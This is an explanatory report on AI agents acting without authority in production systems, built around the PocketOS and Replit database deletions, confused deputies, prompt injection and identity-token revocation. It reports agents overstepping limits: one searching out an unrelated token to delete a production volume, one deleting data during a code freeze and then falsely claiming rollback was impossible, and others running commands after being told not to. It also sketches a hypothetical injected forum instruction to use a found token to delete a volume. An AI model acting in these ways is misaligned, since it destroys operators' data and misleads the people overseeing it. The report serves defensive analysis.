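# Agentic risk: AI agents in production systems that depend on authority

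## What does it mean for a system to depend on authority?

Agentic risk is the danger that a capable AI agent takes an action without approval from anyone entitled to give it, in a live system that stays safe only because few people are allowed to change it. Such systems include customer databases, payment systems, medical records, the controls of power and water plants, and the identity systems that handle logins for all of them. The term "agentic risk" is new, and the people who use it disagree about how much it covers.

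A company's program for paying suppliers is a simple example of a system that depends on authority. A clerk enters the amount and the supplier's bank details, then a manager reviews the entry and releases the money. At each step, the program checks whether the account making the request is on the list for that step. If the manager's account is on the list, its request releases the money. The program does not assess whether the payment is wise, and it has no information about whether the goods arrived or the price was fair. The clerk and manager must judge the payment, and the program only ensures that both take part.

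Computer security divides the program's check into authentication, which establishes who is asking, and authorisation, which determines what that person may do. A credential is a password, key or token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password) that proves an identity to a system and carries that identity's permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a wall around each protected thing, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor possesses. This check does not consider why the visitor wants to enter. The paper likens the contents to diamonds in a vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them.

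The check also doesn't require the visitor to be human. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal. The model produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to give it (for example, "refund", an order number and an amount). The surrounding software executes the call and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then chooses the next step. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers rank the risks in their agentic products, lists mistakes in generating tool calls as a separate risk.

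An early white paper, OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, defined agentic systems by their ability to "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) distinguishes them from ordinary software by where their effects come from. A conventional program's effects follow from logic that somebody specified, so an engineer can trace an unexpected effect back through the code. An agent may receive only a goal. It splits the goal into sub-tasks and selects tools, and its behaviour also depends on its prompts, the documents it retrieves and the state of outside systems.

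A production system is a live system that real customers, patients, payments or equipment depend on, not a test copy. When a company connects an agent to one, the agent logs in like any other user, with its own credential or that of the person it works for. Infosecurity Magazine's *Agentic AI’s Next Breach Will Start in the API Path* lists some of the roles the agent then plays simultaneously: an automated user, a client of the company's internal software, and sometimes a decision-making layer between staff and sensitive systems.

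### Permission and authority

Permission is what a system will technically let an account do. Authority is what the people responsible for the system have entitled someone or something to do, which may be less. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The head of customer service has told it to refund damaged goods up to £50 and pass anything larger to her.

| | The responsible people have approved the action | Nobody entitled to approve it has done so |
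|---|---|---|
| The system permits it | The agent refunds £30 for a broken lamp. | The agent refunds £4,000 to end a long-running complaint. Nobody had set a limit on its account. |
| The system blocks it | The head of customer service tells the agent to cancel a duplicate order, but its account lacks that function. | The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details, and the payment system refuses. |

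An action is unauthorised if nobody entitled to approve it has done so, whether or not the system permits it. Both cells on the right describe unauthorised actions. The lower one is less worrying because the system blocks the attempt. But an agent that comes across a credential with wider permissions can retry the change, and the system will then allow it because the credential is valid.

Under this definition, whether an action is authorised does not depend on its result. The £4,000 refund may have been good business and still unauthorised, while a manager who orders an agent to delete the wrong table has authorised a mistake. Approval also need not be specific to each action, since a standing instruction can cover thousands of small refunds. Some limits are built into the system. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline that withholds from its reservation clerks the function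 that prints passenger lists, so that a police request for a list first reaches the right level of management. Many other limits are never written down or built in, and people can then disagree in good faith about what an agent had authority to do.

An agent can also lose its authority while keeping its permissions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a firm that lets a trading agent place orders by itself, based on tests that assumed a certain level of volatility and liquidity. When the market breaks down, the model, strategy and credentials stay the same, but the firm's reasons for trusting the agent no longer hold. An order already in a queue will still go out unless something checks it again at the moment of execution.

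Some computer-security writers use "authority" for everything a program can bring about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines it as power "granted by a system" to perform operations or make binding decisions, and measures it by the outcomes that a system's participants can actually achieve. In the table's terms, this is permission in a broad sense. The usage is old and respectable, but it leaves no name for the upper right-hand cell, which matters most for agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper contains both senses. Its glossary defines authorising as granting access, but the paper explains "unauthorized" as "contrary to the desire of the person who controls the information", and only "possibly" contrary to the constraints that the machine enforces. It adds that the biggest complication is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user.

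### Least privilege and separation of duties

Two rules, both much older than language models, are meant to keep permission close to authority. Under least privilege, an account gets only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and every user to run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", and the first reason they gave was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. The rule also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For the refund agent, this means a £50 cap on the account itself, which moves the £4,000 refund from the upper right-hand cell of the table to the lower one.

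Limiting an account to the access a job needs requires somebody to know those needs in advance. This is easier for a clerk, whose tasks change little from week to week, than for an agent that works out its own steps, so whoever sets up the agent's account has an ongoing reason to grant broad access. Infosecurity Magazine describes how this tends to happen when a team grants broad permissions so that a pilot runs smoothly, the pilot becomes daily use, and nobody takes responsibility for reviewing the access. This is a practitioner's description in the trade press, without data on how often it happens, though the same article notes that forgotten keys and over-privileged service accounts were familiar failures long before agents.

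Separation of duties is the rule that no single person or account can complete a sensitive action alone. The clerk and the manager are an example. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar principle, which they credited to Roger Needham. They wrote that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Banks use this principle for safe-deposit boxes, and armed forces use it for launching nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues cite Clark and Wilson's 1987 work first for the usual form of the rule, that a sensitive task must involve several distinct participants.

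Their own contribution is a way to measure how much separation a system really has. For each outcome that matters, such as the deletion of a file outside the agent's workspace, they look for the smallest group of participants who can together bring it about. In their banking illustration, a case handler without access to payments cannot compensate a client. If the case handler has direct access, the smallest sufficient group has one member, and if a payment reviewer is also required, it has two. A system's separation score is the average size of these smallest groups over all the outcomes it can achieve. A score of 1 means that each achievable outcome has at least one participant who can bring it about alone.

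Chen and colleagues then scored three coding agents on a list of 599 outcomes. OpenAI's Codex has two modes in which some actions need a second participant's approval. In either of them the system could achieve 597 of the outcomes. The agent could manage 318 alone and needed the second participant for the other 279, which gives

(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47.

In Full Access mode, the agent could manage all 599 outcomes alone, for a score of exactly 1. Switching to this mode added only two outcomes to what the system could do, but it removed the second participant from 279. Another agent, OpenCode, has a planning mode that switches off the main agent's ordinary file editing, but the agent can still alter the same files from its command line. All 537 outcomes that were within reach in the normal mode remained within reach in planning mode, and none required the user.

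These figures describe what is possible under each setting, not how often an agent would do it. The score also counts participants without accounting for how independent they are. The two Codex modes both score 1.47, although the second participant is the user in one and another language model in the other. Two models may well make the same mistake for the same reason, which a clerk and a manager seldom do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools that developers have built for agents, points out that agents' actions are often more correlated than the human actions they replace, because the models have had similar training.

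### What people bring besides access

Suppose an old setting lets the clerk's account release payments as well as enter them. This may cause no harm for years, because the company is relying on the clerk for safeguards that the software doesn't provide. She learned in her first week that releasing payments is the manager's job. If she received an email asking for an urgent transfer to a new bank account, she would find it odd and ask someone about it in person. If she paid herself, she would lose her job and might go to prison. And if something did go wrong, the company would have someone to question.

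Shajari bases his case for new controls on the observation that organisations routinely give trusted insiders a great deal of power, which is tolerable partly because of professional judgment, supervision, procedure and the prospect of punishment. An employee may be able and formally cleared to do something and still refrain because the circumstances make it wrong. Software can reproduce some of these restraints. A company can express a procedure as a policy that the system enforces, and it can turn supervision into a required human approval. Other restraints have no straightforward equivalent. An agent has no career or reputation to protect and does not face punishment as a person does, and a company cannot assume that the agent will recognise an exceptional case and hold back on its own.

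The last claim is limited to "cannot assume" because agents do have some similar safeguards. An operator can write the company's rules into an agent's instructions, which works like the clerk's first week. Developers also train models to decline some requests and to ask before risky steps, which sometimes works like her hesitation. But agents lack the backing that makes those habits dependable enough in a person for a company to leave the old setting in place.

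Dykstra arrives at a similar view from an objection. Organisations have always delegated work to people whose minds they cannot inspect, so why should delegation to software be any worse? His answer is that people come with an infrastructure of accountability already attached:

- A colleague who signs off a change can face questions and sanctions. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for somebody to be.
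- Meetings, sign-offs and audits run at the speed of human work, and the volume of an agent's output can swamp them.
- To manipulate an employee, an outsider has to deceive a person, and companies train staff against that. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads has a chance of steering it.
- People say that they do not know, or take a doubtful case to somebody else. Current models write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

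He concedes that insiders also steal, and that groups of people lose track of who is responsible. He claims only that existing safeguards developed around human delegates. The Five Eyes intelligence agencies have reached much the same conclusion, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*. The argument remains conceptual, because neither Dykstra nor Shajari compares the conduct of agents with that of employees who have the same access, and Shajari's tests cover his own control software in a simulated trading system.

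Ignorance is another human safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that in some settings a code of ethics, or a lack of knowledge about computers, protects information well enough, and they listed ignorance with contracts and barbed wire among the protections outside the machine. The clerk whose account has too many permissions may never find out that she could release a payment, let alone how to delete the table of suppliers. A language model that can write database commands doesn't have this limitation, so it could use a permission that went unused for ten years because nobody who had it knew what to do with it.

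### The term "agentic risk"

Agentic risk has no agreed definition. The definition closest to the sense given at the start comes from the identity-security trade. NHIMG's glossary entry *Agentic risk* describes the exposure that arises when an AI system can make decisions, use tools or act with limited human intervention, and stresses that the system may take an unsafe path once it has access. The entry does not distinguish between what the system permits and what anyone approved. The voluntary framework of January 2026 from Singapore's media and technology regulator comes closer to that distinction. As summarised in HackerNoon's *Marco de gobernanza de la IA 2026* (2026), it lists five kinds of harm: unauthorised actions (those outside an agent's permitted scope), mistaken actions, biased actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems.

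Auditors and researchers mostly use the plural, "agentic AI risks", as the title of a list. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) describes this as the newest established category in its scheme, and the frameworks it links to the category all date from 2025 and 2026. One of its examples, an agent with deletion access that reads more into an instruction than the instruction contained, fits the narrow sense exactly. Other lists are much broader. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) includes an agent that takes a needlessly long route to its goal and so costs more. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, lists both the misconfiguration of system resources and reliance on outdated websites.

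A definition that broad suits a team that wants a checklist. It is less useful for thinking about authority, because a slow agent and an agent that deletes a customer database need different remedies, applied by different people. The narrow definition leaves out many things that may go wrong with agents, including harmful actions that a manager ordered.

Others doubt that the category is needed. In *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, an opinion piece for TechRadar, Cosgrove (2026) argues that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. This is hard to dispute for permissions. The missing limit on the refund account was a fault before anyone connected an agent to it. But while a person used the account, training, hesitation and the fear of dismissal helped prevent that fault from causing a loss. The company gives up much of this protection when it hands the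 credential to an agent, so the risk is different in practice even though the fault is old.

A chatbot that invents a refund policy misleads a customer, but the harm depends on someone reading the answer and acting on it. Once an agent uses tools, the risk extends to action, identity and permission, according to *The Integrator Advantage* (2026). In a worked example, *For AI Developers*, by Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), scores the risks of a fact-checking agent by impact and likelihood. Invented content gets 4 on both measures because it would defeat the purpose of a fact-checker. Overwriting or deleting database tables gets 1 on both because the agent can only read. If the same model had permission to write to the database, the score for that second risk would have to change. More generally, according to *How are AI agents used?*, the model determines how strongly an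 agent tends to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency can do any damage.

Criminal use of agents is also a separate problem, and the same survey distinguishes agent tools that make crime cheaper from mistakes and misalignment. A thief who sends an agent to break into a bank wants the break-in, whereas agentic risk concerns agents that were given a legitimate task and produced a result nobody wanted. Prompt injection falls between the two. An outsider places text in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The outsider's intent is criminal, but the agent belongs to the company and uses the company's permissions on behalf of someone who has none. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy.

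## How can an ordinary task end in a deleted database?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, and Railway, which hosted the database, published its own a few days later. According to both, the agent was doing a routine task and nobody meant any harm. But both companies had reputations to protect, and Crane had already contacted a lawyer, so it matters which company made each claim.

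### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, Anysphere's coding assistant, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that it was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch, which he does not describe further. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the block of storage that holds a database's files. This isn't an absurd idea on a test system. Some databases set their password only when they first set up their storage, so developers whose password no longer matches sometimes wipe the storage and start again.

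A rule that a person must approve every deletion would have stopped the agent at this point. Crane reports that Cursor documents guardrails that can block commands harmful to a production environment, and that it stresses human approval for privileged operations in its published advice. He doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask him before running commands.

The agent then needed a credential that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. If the company had kept the token in a password vault, or confined the agent to the folder it was working in, the agent would have had no token to send and its attempt would have failed.

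A narrower token might also have stopped the deletion, but the two companies disagree about whether PocketOS could have had one. Crane says every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says customers could already choose a token for a whole account, one workspace, one project, or a single environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, which fits Crane's complaint that he got no warning.

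But as Abdelwahab describes them, these tokens differ in where they work, not in which operations they allow. He also lists a method with finer permissions, designed for outside applications that act for a user. A token restricted to the test environment could not have deleted a production volume. But if PocketOS needed the token to manage the web addresses of its live service, the token would have had to cover production, and the deletion would still have gone through. Only a token limited to domain operations would have fit the job, so Crane's complaint is largely valid on this point.

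The deletion took one request to Railway's programming interface, or API, which lets programs send the sort of commands that people give through the company's web dashboard. The request contained the token, the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, a string beginning 3d2c42fb that doesn't show whether the volume holds test data or a business's live data. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume. Crane says this took nine seconds, which leaves a supervisor little chance to intervene. Like the £4,000 refund, the deletion was unauthorised, although the system permitted it.

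Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion reversible. When a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway kept the data for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. The API skipped this step and deleted the data immediately. Abdelwahab explains that the API had always worked this way, and that customers' automated scripts for testing and releasing software relied on commands running immediately.

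The gap was already public. Railway's developer guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, warned that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data. Another customer had lost a production database to the same command eleven days before PocketOS did. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes a database that would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. The customer deleted one through the API to clear the conflict, but it held the production data. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Yet when Crane reported his own loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible".

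The customer on the forum was authorised to delete volumes but picked the wrong one, whereas the PocketOS agent had no authority to delete anything. Railway's software handled both requests the same way because it could check only the token.

PocketOS's backups disappeared with the volume. Railway's documentation listed this as a known limitation of its backup feature: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." A recent copy that the agent's token couldn't reach, with another company or under another account, would have survived. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

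Railway changed the API within about a week. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data in a single exchange. Abdelwahab writes that the company now delays the deletion of backups too, and that it will reconsider how it presents the choice of token. He also writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That is a fair claim about this command, but the delay would not help if an agent logged in to a database and emptied its tables, because doing so does not delete a volume.

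### Where the accounts differ

Crane says that nobody asked the agent to delete anything or gave it access to Railway. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that when critics online said he had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) instead reports that PocketOS had granted the agent a Railway key for routine infrastructure optimisation, and that the agent misinterpreted an instruction to "clean up unused resources". The article attributes this account to Crane, but his post contains none of these details. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, also writes that PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access.

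Crane's version is better supported. He was there, his account is specific, and Railway confirms what he says about the token and the request. Railway's agreement about the instructions is weaker evidence. The company could see the request in its own systems but presumably not what PocketOS had typed into Cursor, so Abdelwahab's statement that nobody told the agent to delete a database probably relies on what Crane said. Crane also has an interest in this version, because he looks better if the agent found the token itself than if he gave it one.

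The dispute over "gave" and "found" affects who is to blame more than how dangerous the situation was. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything an agent could alter, expose or destroy with the credentials it can reach. The PocketOS agent could read the file containing the token, so the production database was within its blast radius before the task began.

Accounts of the recovery differ mainly by when they were given. On 25 April Crane wrote that PocketOS had gone back to its three-month-old backup and lost the reservations made since then. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), which describes the restoration as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back. He says the deletion made the backups look unavailable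 on the customer's screen, but Railway keeps separate off-site disaster copies. He does not say which copy Railway restored. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months' data, but it gives no source, and its description matches what Crane wrote before the recovery. PocketOS therefore probably got back all or nearly all of its data after about three days.

### The agent's "confession"

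Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the reply made the story famous. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle in its instructions. Crane called this a confession, and so did many headlines.

A language model answers such a question as it produces any other text, by continuing the conversation. That conversation contained the rules, the commands the agent had run, and a question from a man whose database had just been deleted. An apology that goes through the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever process inside the model led to the deletion. The apology may be accurate, but the model did not write it by consulting a record of its reasons. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details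 that the chatbot reported about itself.

An investigator could use the session log to check some of the agent's reply, such as whether it opened Railway's documentation before sending the request, but not whether it "guessed". One of the rules the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A request to a hosting company to delete a volume isn't a git command, so the agent didn't break the rule as literally written. An employee would understand the rule's purpose and apply it to the database. The agent made the same connection in its reply, but only after the deletion.

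Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, finds the agent's explanation revealing because it described how the agent had guessed and had bypassed explicit rules. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes his conclusion that this was an access control failure, made possible by unconstrained autonomy. His conclusion is reasonable, but the token is enough to support it without the agent's explanation.

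### Replit and a Swedish television edit

The Replit case of July 2025 shows how wrong an agent's account of its own actions can be. Replit sells a service whose agent builds and runs software from written requests. Vanlightly recounts how the agent deleted the production database of one user, Jason Lemkin, during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good and that a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

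Lemkin and Crane both report that their agent's instructions contained a limit. Both deletions went through, so nothing in the software enforced it. Lemkin's instruction was much clearer, because a ban on touching anything plainly covers a production database, while Crane's agent had a general task and a set of rules written with other commands in mind. The Replit case is therefore stronger evidence that a written prohibition can fail even when its meaning is not in doubt, though that evidence comes mostly from Lemkin's own posts.

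A more recent story should not count as evidence yet. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of the reality competition *The Challenge* weeks before its premiere. Unnamed sources told the paper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. TV4, which commissioned the programme, confirmed that the edit was lost and postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

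TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. A spokesman first blamed a technical failure. The programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no independently acting AI agent was involved and that the main problem was a backup system that had not worked. Finally, the channel announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 has kept the details private. The claim that an AI agent was responsible therefore rests on anonymous sources and is denied by a company with an obvious interest in the matter. Nobody has published a log or a named witness's account that would settle it.

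### Four routes to an unauthorised action

Excessive permissions alone are enough for an agent to cause damage. The Replit agent had permission to delete the database it was working on, and the only safeguard was an instruction. The traditional remedy is least privilege.

The PocketOS agent, on Crane's account, instead used a credential that nobody had meant it to have. This risk is harder to spot in advance. A manager who reviewed the permissions of the agent's own account would have found nothing alarming, because PocketOS had made the token for another purpose and left it in a file. Unlike a colleague who comes across such a token, an agent looking for a way to complete a request has a reason to try it.

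Sometimes the agent has suitable access but misunderstands what it should do with it. Business Today's version of the PocketOS story would be an example, if it were true. The instruction "Clean up unused resources" doesn't specify which resources count as unused or who decides. An employee would probably ask, or would know that the business depends on the large volume with the dull name. Abdelwahab points out that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that this interpretation can drift. He adds that people know "production" and "staging" are different even where the API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't know this or is wrong about which is which.

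Agents sometimes ignore instructions for reasons other than misreading them. Crane cites an incident from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug in how the program enforced the limits of its planning mode, which is supposed to let an agent read and propose but not act. The bug was in the software around the model, so clearer wording from the user would not have fixed it.

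The last route, the confused deputy, requires a second person. Norm Hardy introduced the term in a short 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*, with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler belonged to a company that sold time on a shared computer. The operators had given it permission to write files in a protected system directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The same directory held the company's billing records.

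Users could ask the compiler to save debugging output to a file of their choice. One user gave the name of the billing file. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

No part of the system malfunctioned. Hardy argued that the compiler held permissions from two sources, the operators and the user, and had no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. The operating system could check only whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, when it needed to check whether the user was. He proposed a design in which a user who names a file must also pass along the permission to write to it. A user without permission to write to the billing file could not then have used the compiler to do so.

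Guidance on the security of AI agents contains a modern version of the story. An organisation gives an agent wide permissions so that it can install software patches. Those permissions also let it delete the firewall logs, which record the traffic the network let in or refused. A user who is not allowed to delete the logs asks the agent to do it. If it complies, somebody with no authority over the logs has destroyed evidence that investigators would want after a break-in, and the system shows a deletion by an authorised account.

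Hardy's compiler accepted only a file name from its users, but an agent accepts ordinary language, so nobody can list in advance the requests that might misuse its permissions. The organisation could have the agent act with the permissions of whoever is asking, similar to what Hardy proposed, and the attempt to delete the logs would then fail. This works only if the agent's instructions come from the person asking.

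### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

Prompt injection breaks that condition. A language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part came from and train models to give the operator's rules more weight than a sentence on a web page. But the model learns this distinction from examples and applies it inconsistently. It has no fixed list of whose sentences count as instructions, unlike the supplier-payment program, which has a list of accounts for each step.

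Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a database will not start. The agent may read error messages, code comments, a component's manual and a few forum threads about the same error. Outsiders can write in several of these places. One might post a forum reply advising anyone with this problem to look for an account token in the configuration files and use it to delete the old volume. An agent that takes the reply for expert advice might then repeat what happened at PocketOS, except that someone would have intended the deletion. Nothing in either company's account suggests that an outsider planted instructions in Crane's case.

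The agent in this example would act with the developer's permissions, so Hardy's remedy would not stop it. The developer is allowed to delete volumes, and the request appears to come from the developer. The system cannot detect that a stranger suggested it.

Telling the agent to ignore every instruction it reads isn't practical either. Manuals consist largely of instructions, and a good error message often contains the command that fixes the error. An agent that ignored them all would be of little use for repairing software. It has to judge which instructions to follow for its task, and an attacker who can write to a place the agent reads can try to influence that judgment by adding instructions there.

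According to Information Age, researchers from MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other American universities tested agents that had access to file systems, email and other accounts. The researchers reported in February 2026 that some agents disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive actions on the systems. They also reported that agents were vulnerable to people who pretended to be someone else, and that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. An agent can pick up instructions from another agent's messages just as it can from a web page.

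### Why agents press on

Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that tools, not agents, are to blame for such deletions. This diagnosis suits his employer, Prisma, which makes database tools, though it is partly right. One customer had already lost a database through Railway's API before any agent was publicly involved, and a 48-hour delay would have saved both that customer's database and Crane's. But a dangerous tool does not explain why an agent with a routine job in a test environment searched for a token.

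An ordinary task can end in a deleted database partly because agents keep going when something fails, which is also what makes them useful. Software work rarely succeeds at the first attempt. A file is missing, a test fails, or a component has the wrong version, and the agent reads the error and tries something else. An agent that stopped to ask about every error would save its user very little time. Developers also train agents largely on tasks scored by whether the work gets done, and customers pay for the same result.

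A deliberate limit often looks to an agent like another error. "File not found" and "access denied" both reach the model as a line of text after a tool call. The first usually indicates a fault that the agent should work around, while the second may mean that somebody has decided the agent should not take that action. The text often doesn't show which it is. At PocketOS, the mismatched credential may have been an ordinary fault, and Crane does not suggest that he meant it as a barrier. But the agent's task came without a credential for deleting volumes, and this limited what it could do until it treated the missing credential as a problem to fix. Madden also mentions an agent that responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables.

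Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to continue and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair the first error. He gives no data, and the contrast is less clear in posts on his own company's forum. The customer who lost a database on 13 April had also met an obstacle and tried to clear it by deleting a volume. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another Railway customer, meirelon, describes running the same deletion repeatedly after the change to the API, because the volumes kept appearing in the list. The volumes were already in their 48-hour waiting period. The customer suggests that a message saying so would have ended the investigation "at the first attempt instead of the fifth".

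People also press on when a system tells them too little, but they do so more slowly and with some idea of what they should leave alone. Better evidence about agents comes from Anthropic. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* describes a report in which the company warned that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended strategies to reach their goals, some of which conflict with what they were supposed to achieve. According to the same article, in July 2026 the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website while carrying out test tasks. The Insider adds that the company's agents submitted 20 incomplete and false visa applications through the US State Department's website. Neither article explains what obstacle the agents had met, so persistence is only a plausible cause of these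 two incidents.

A clearer message could help an agent, as it would have helped the customer with the lingering volumes. An agent that reads "Access denied: only the head of infrastructure may delete production volumes" at least learns that the obstacle is intentional and whom to ask. It may still treat the refusal as a problem to solve, as the Replit agent's behaviour during the code freeze suggests. If it then finds a token that the system accepts, the message will not stop it.

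## What changes when an agent can reach identity systems or physical infrastructure?

The PocketOS agent could destroy only what one token covered. An agent can do wider damage in a system where a single change affects many other systems. Examples include an identity provider, which signs people and programs in to a company's other software, and the controls that open valves and switch power in a plant.

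### How an identity provider distributes permissions

A company with many applications can run all its logins through one identity provider, such as Microsoft's Entra ID, instead of keeping a separate list of users for each application. According to Microsoft, when somebody signs in, Entra ID applies the company's access policies and issues an access token and a refresh token. The person's program presents the access token to the application, which lets the person in. The access token expires after an hour by default. The program then sends the refresh token to Entra ID, which applies the policies again and issues a new pair, usually without the user noticing. Software, including an AI agent, can get access tokens from the same service.

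A token can also list the holder's roles, which are labels such as "reader" or "administrator" that each application translates into permissions. Administrators assign these roles in the identity provider, often to a group of people at once.

Whoever administers the identity provider controls permissions in every application connected to it. If the supplier-payment program takes its list of managers from the identity provider, an administrator there can add the clerk to that list, and the clerk can then both enter and release a payment. An agent with the same power can give the necessary role to any account, including its own, without having access to the payment program. Its blast radius therefore covers every connected application. A £50 cap on a refund agent's account offers little protection if that agent can also edit roles.

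### One mistaken role change

In a hypothetical company, an agent handles staff requests for access, and a manager asks it to let forty contractors see the figures in the finance system. Two roles have similar names, one for reading reports and one for administering the system. The agent gives the contractors the administrator role, which the expenses system and the document store also recognise. The identity provider accepts the change because the agent's account is allowed to assign roles.

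Over the next hour the contractors' access tokens expire, and their programs fetch new ones that carry the administrator role. Nobody has changed the three applications. One contractor's backup script copies every folder it can open, so it starts copying salary files. Another contractor finds a new menu and creates a key that lets her reporting tool log in to the finance system. Neither contractor means any harm. At 11:00 an administrator spots the mistake and removes the role.

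| What exists at 11:00 | Effect of removing the role |
|---|---|
| Requests for new tokens | The identity provider issues tokens without the role. |
| Access tokens that already carry the role | They normally work until they expire. |
| Sessions that the applications opened themselves | They continue until the application ends them or checks again. |
| The key in the finance system | It keeps working until somebody deletes it there. |
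| The copied salary files | They stay on the contractor's laptop. |

The old access tokens keep working because an application normally checks only that a token is genuine and has not expired, without checking with the identity provider for changes since it was issued. Even if an administrator suspects an attack, disables the user's account and revokes its refresh tokens, any access token already issued still works for up to 90 minutes, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft says the delay is up to an hour by default in its Microsoft 365 admin centre, where it also applies to administrators who have lost their rights.

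Many web applications issue their own session token after the first login, and Microsoft warns that Entra ID cannot directly revoke it. The application may never send the user back to Entra ID while that token is valid, so a session can continue after Entra ID revokes the user's access.

Microsoft has a faster method, continuous access evaluation, which notifies an application of certain events so it can reject a token before the token expires. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. The first version focused on email, Teams and SharePoint. An extension to Power Platform, Microsoft's tools for building business software, began in January 2026, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*.

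The events that trigger this method include disabling an account, changing a password and revoking a user's refresh tokens. Removing a role is not on Microsoft's list, and a change in group membership may not take effect for up to a day. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on the events to end them early. The administrator in the scenario should therefore revoke the contractors' sessions as well as remove the role. Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk.

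Wrongly disabling an account also takes time to undo. If an agent does this and an administrator promptly re-enables the account, Microsoft expects a delay of about 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams and 35 to 40 minutes in its email service. This would matter if the account belonged to the engineer on call during an outage.

An hour's delay in cutting off access may be acceptable when an employee leaves the company. It is a long time for an agent, given that the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. A company that disables a misbehaving agent's account also has to stop the program that runs the agent, or the agent can keep using the tokens it already has.

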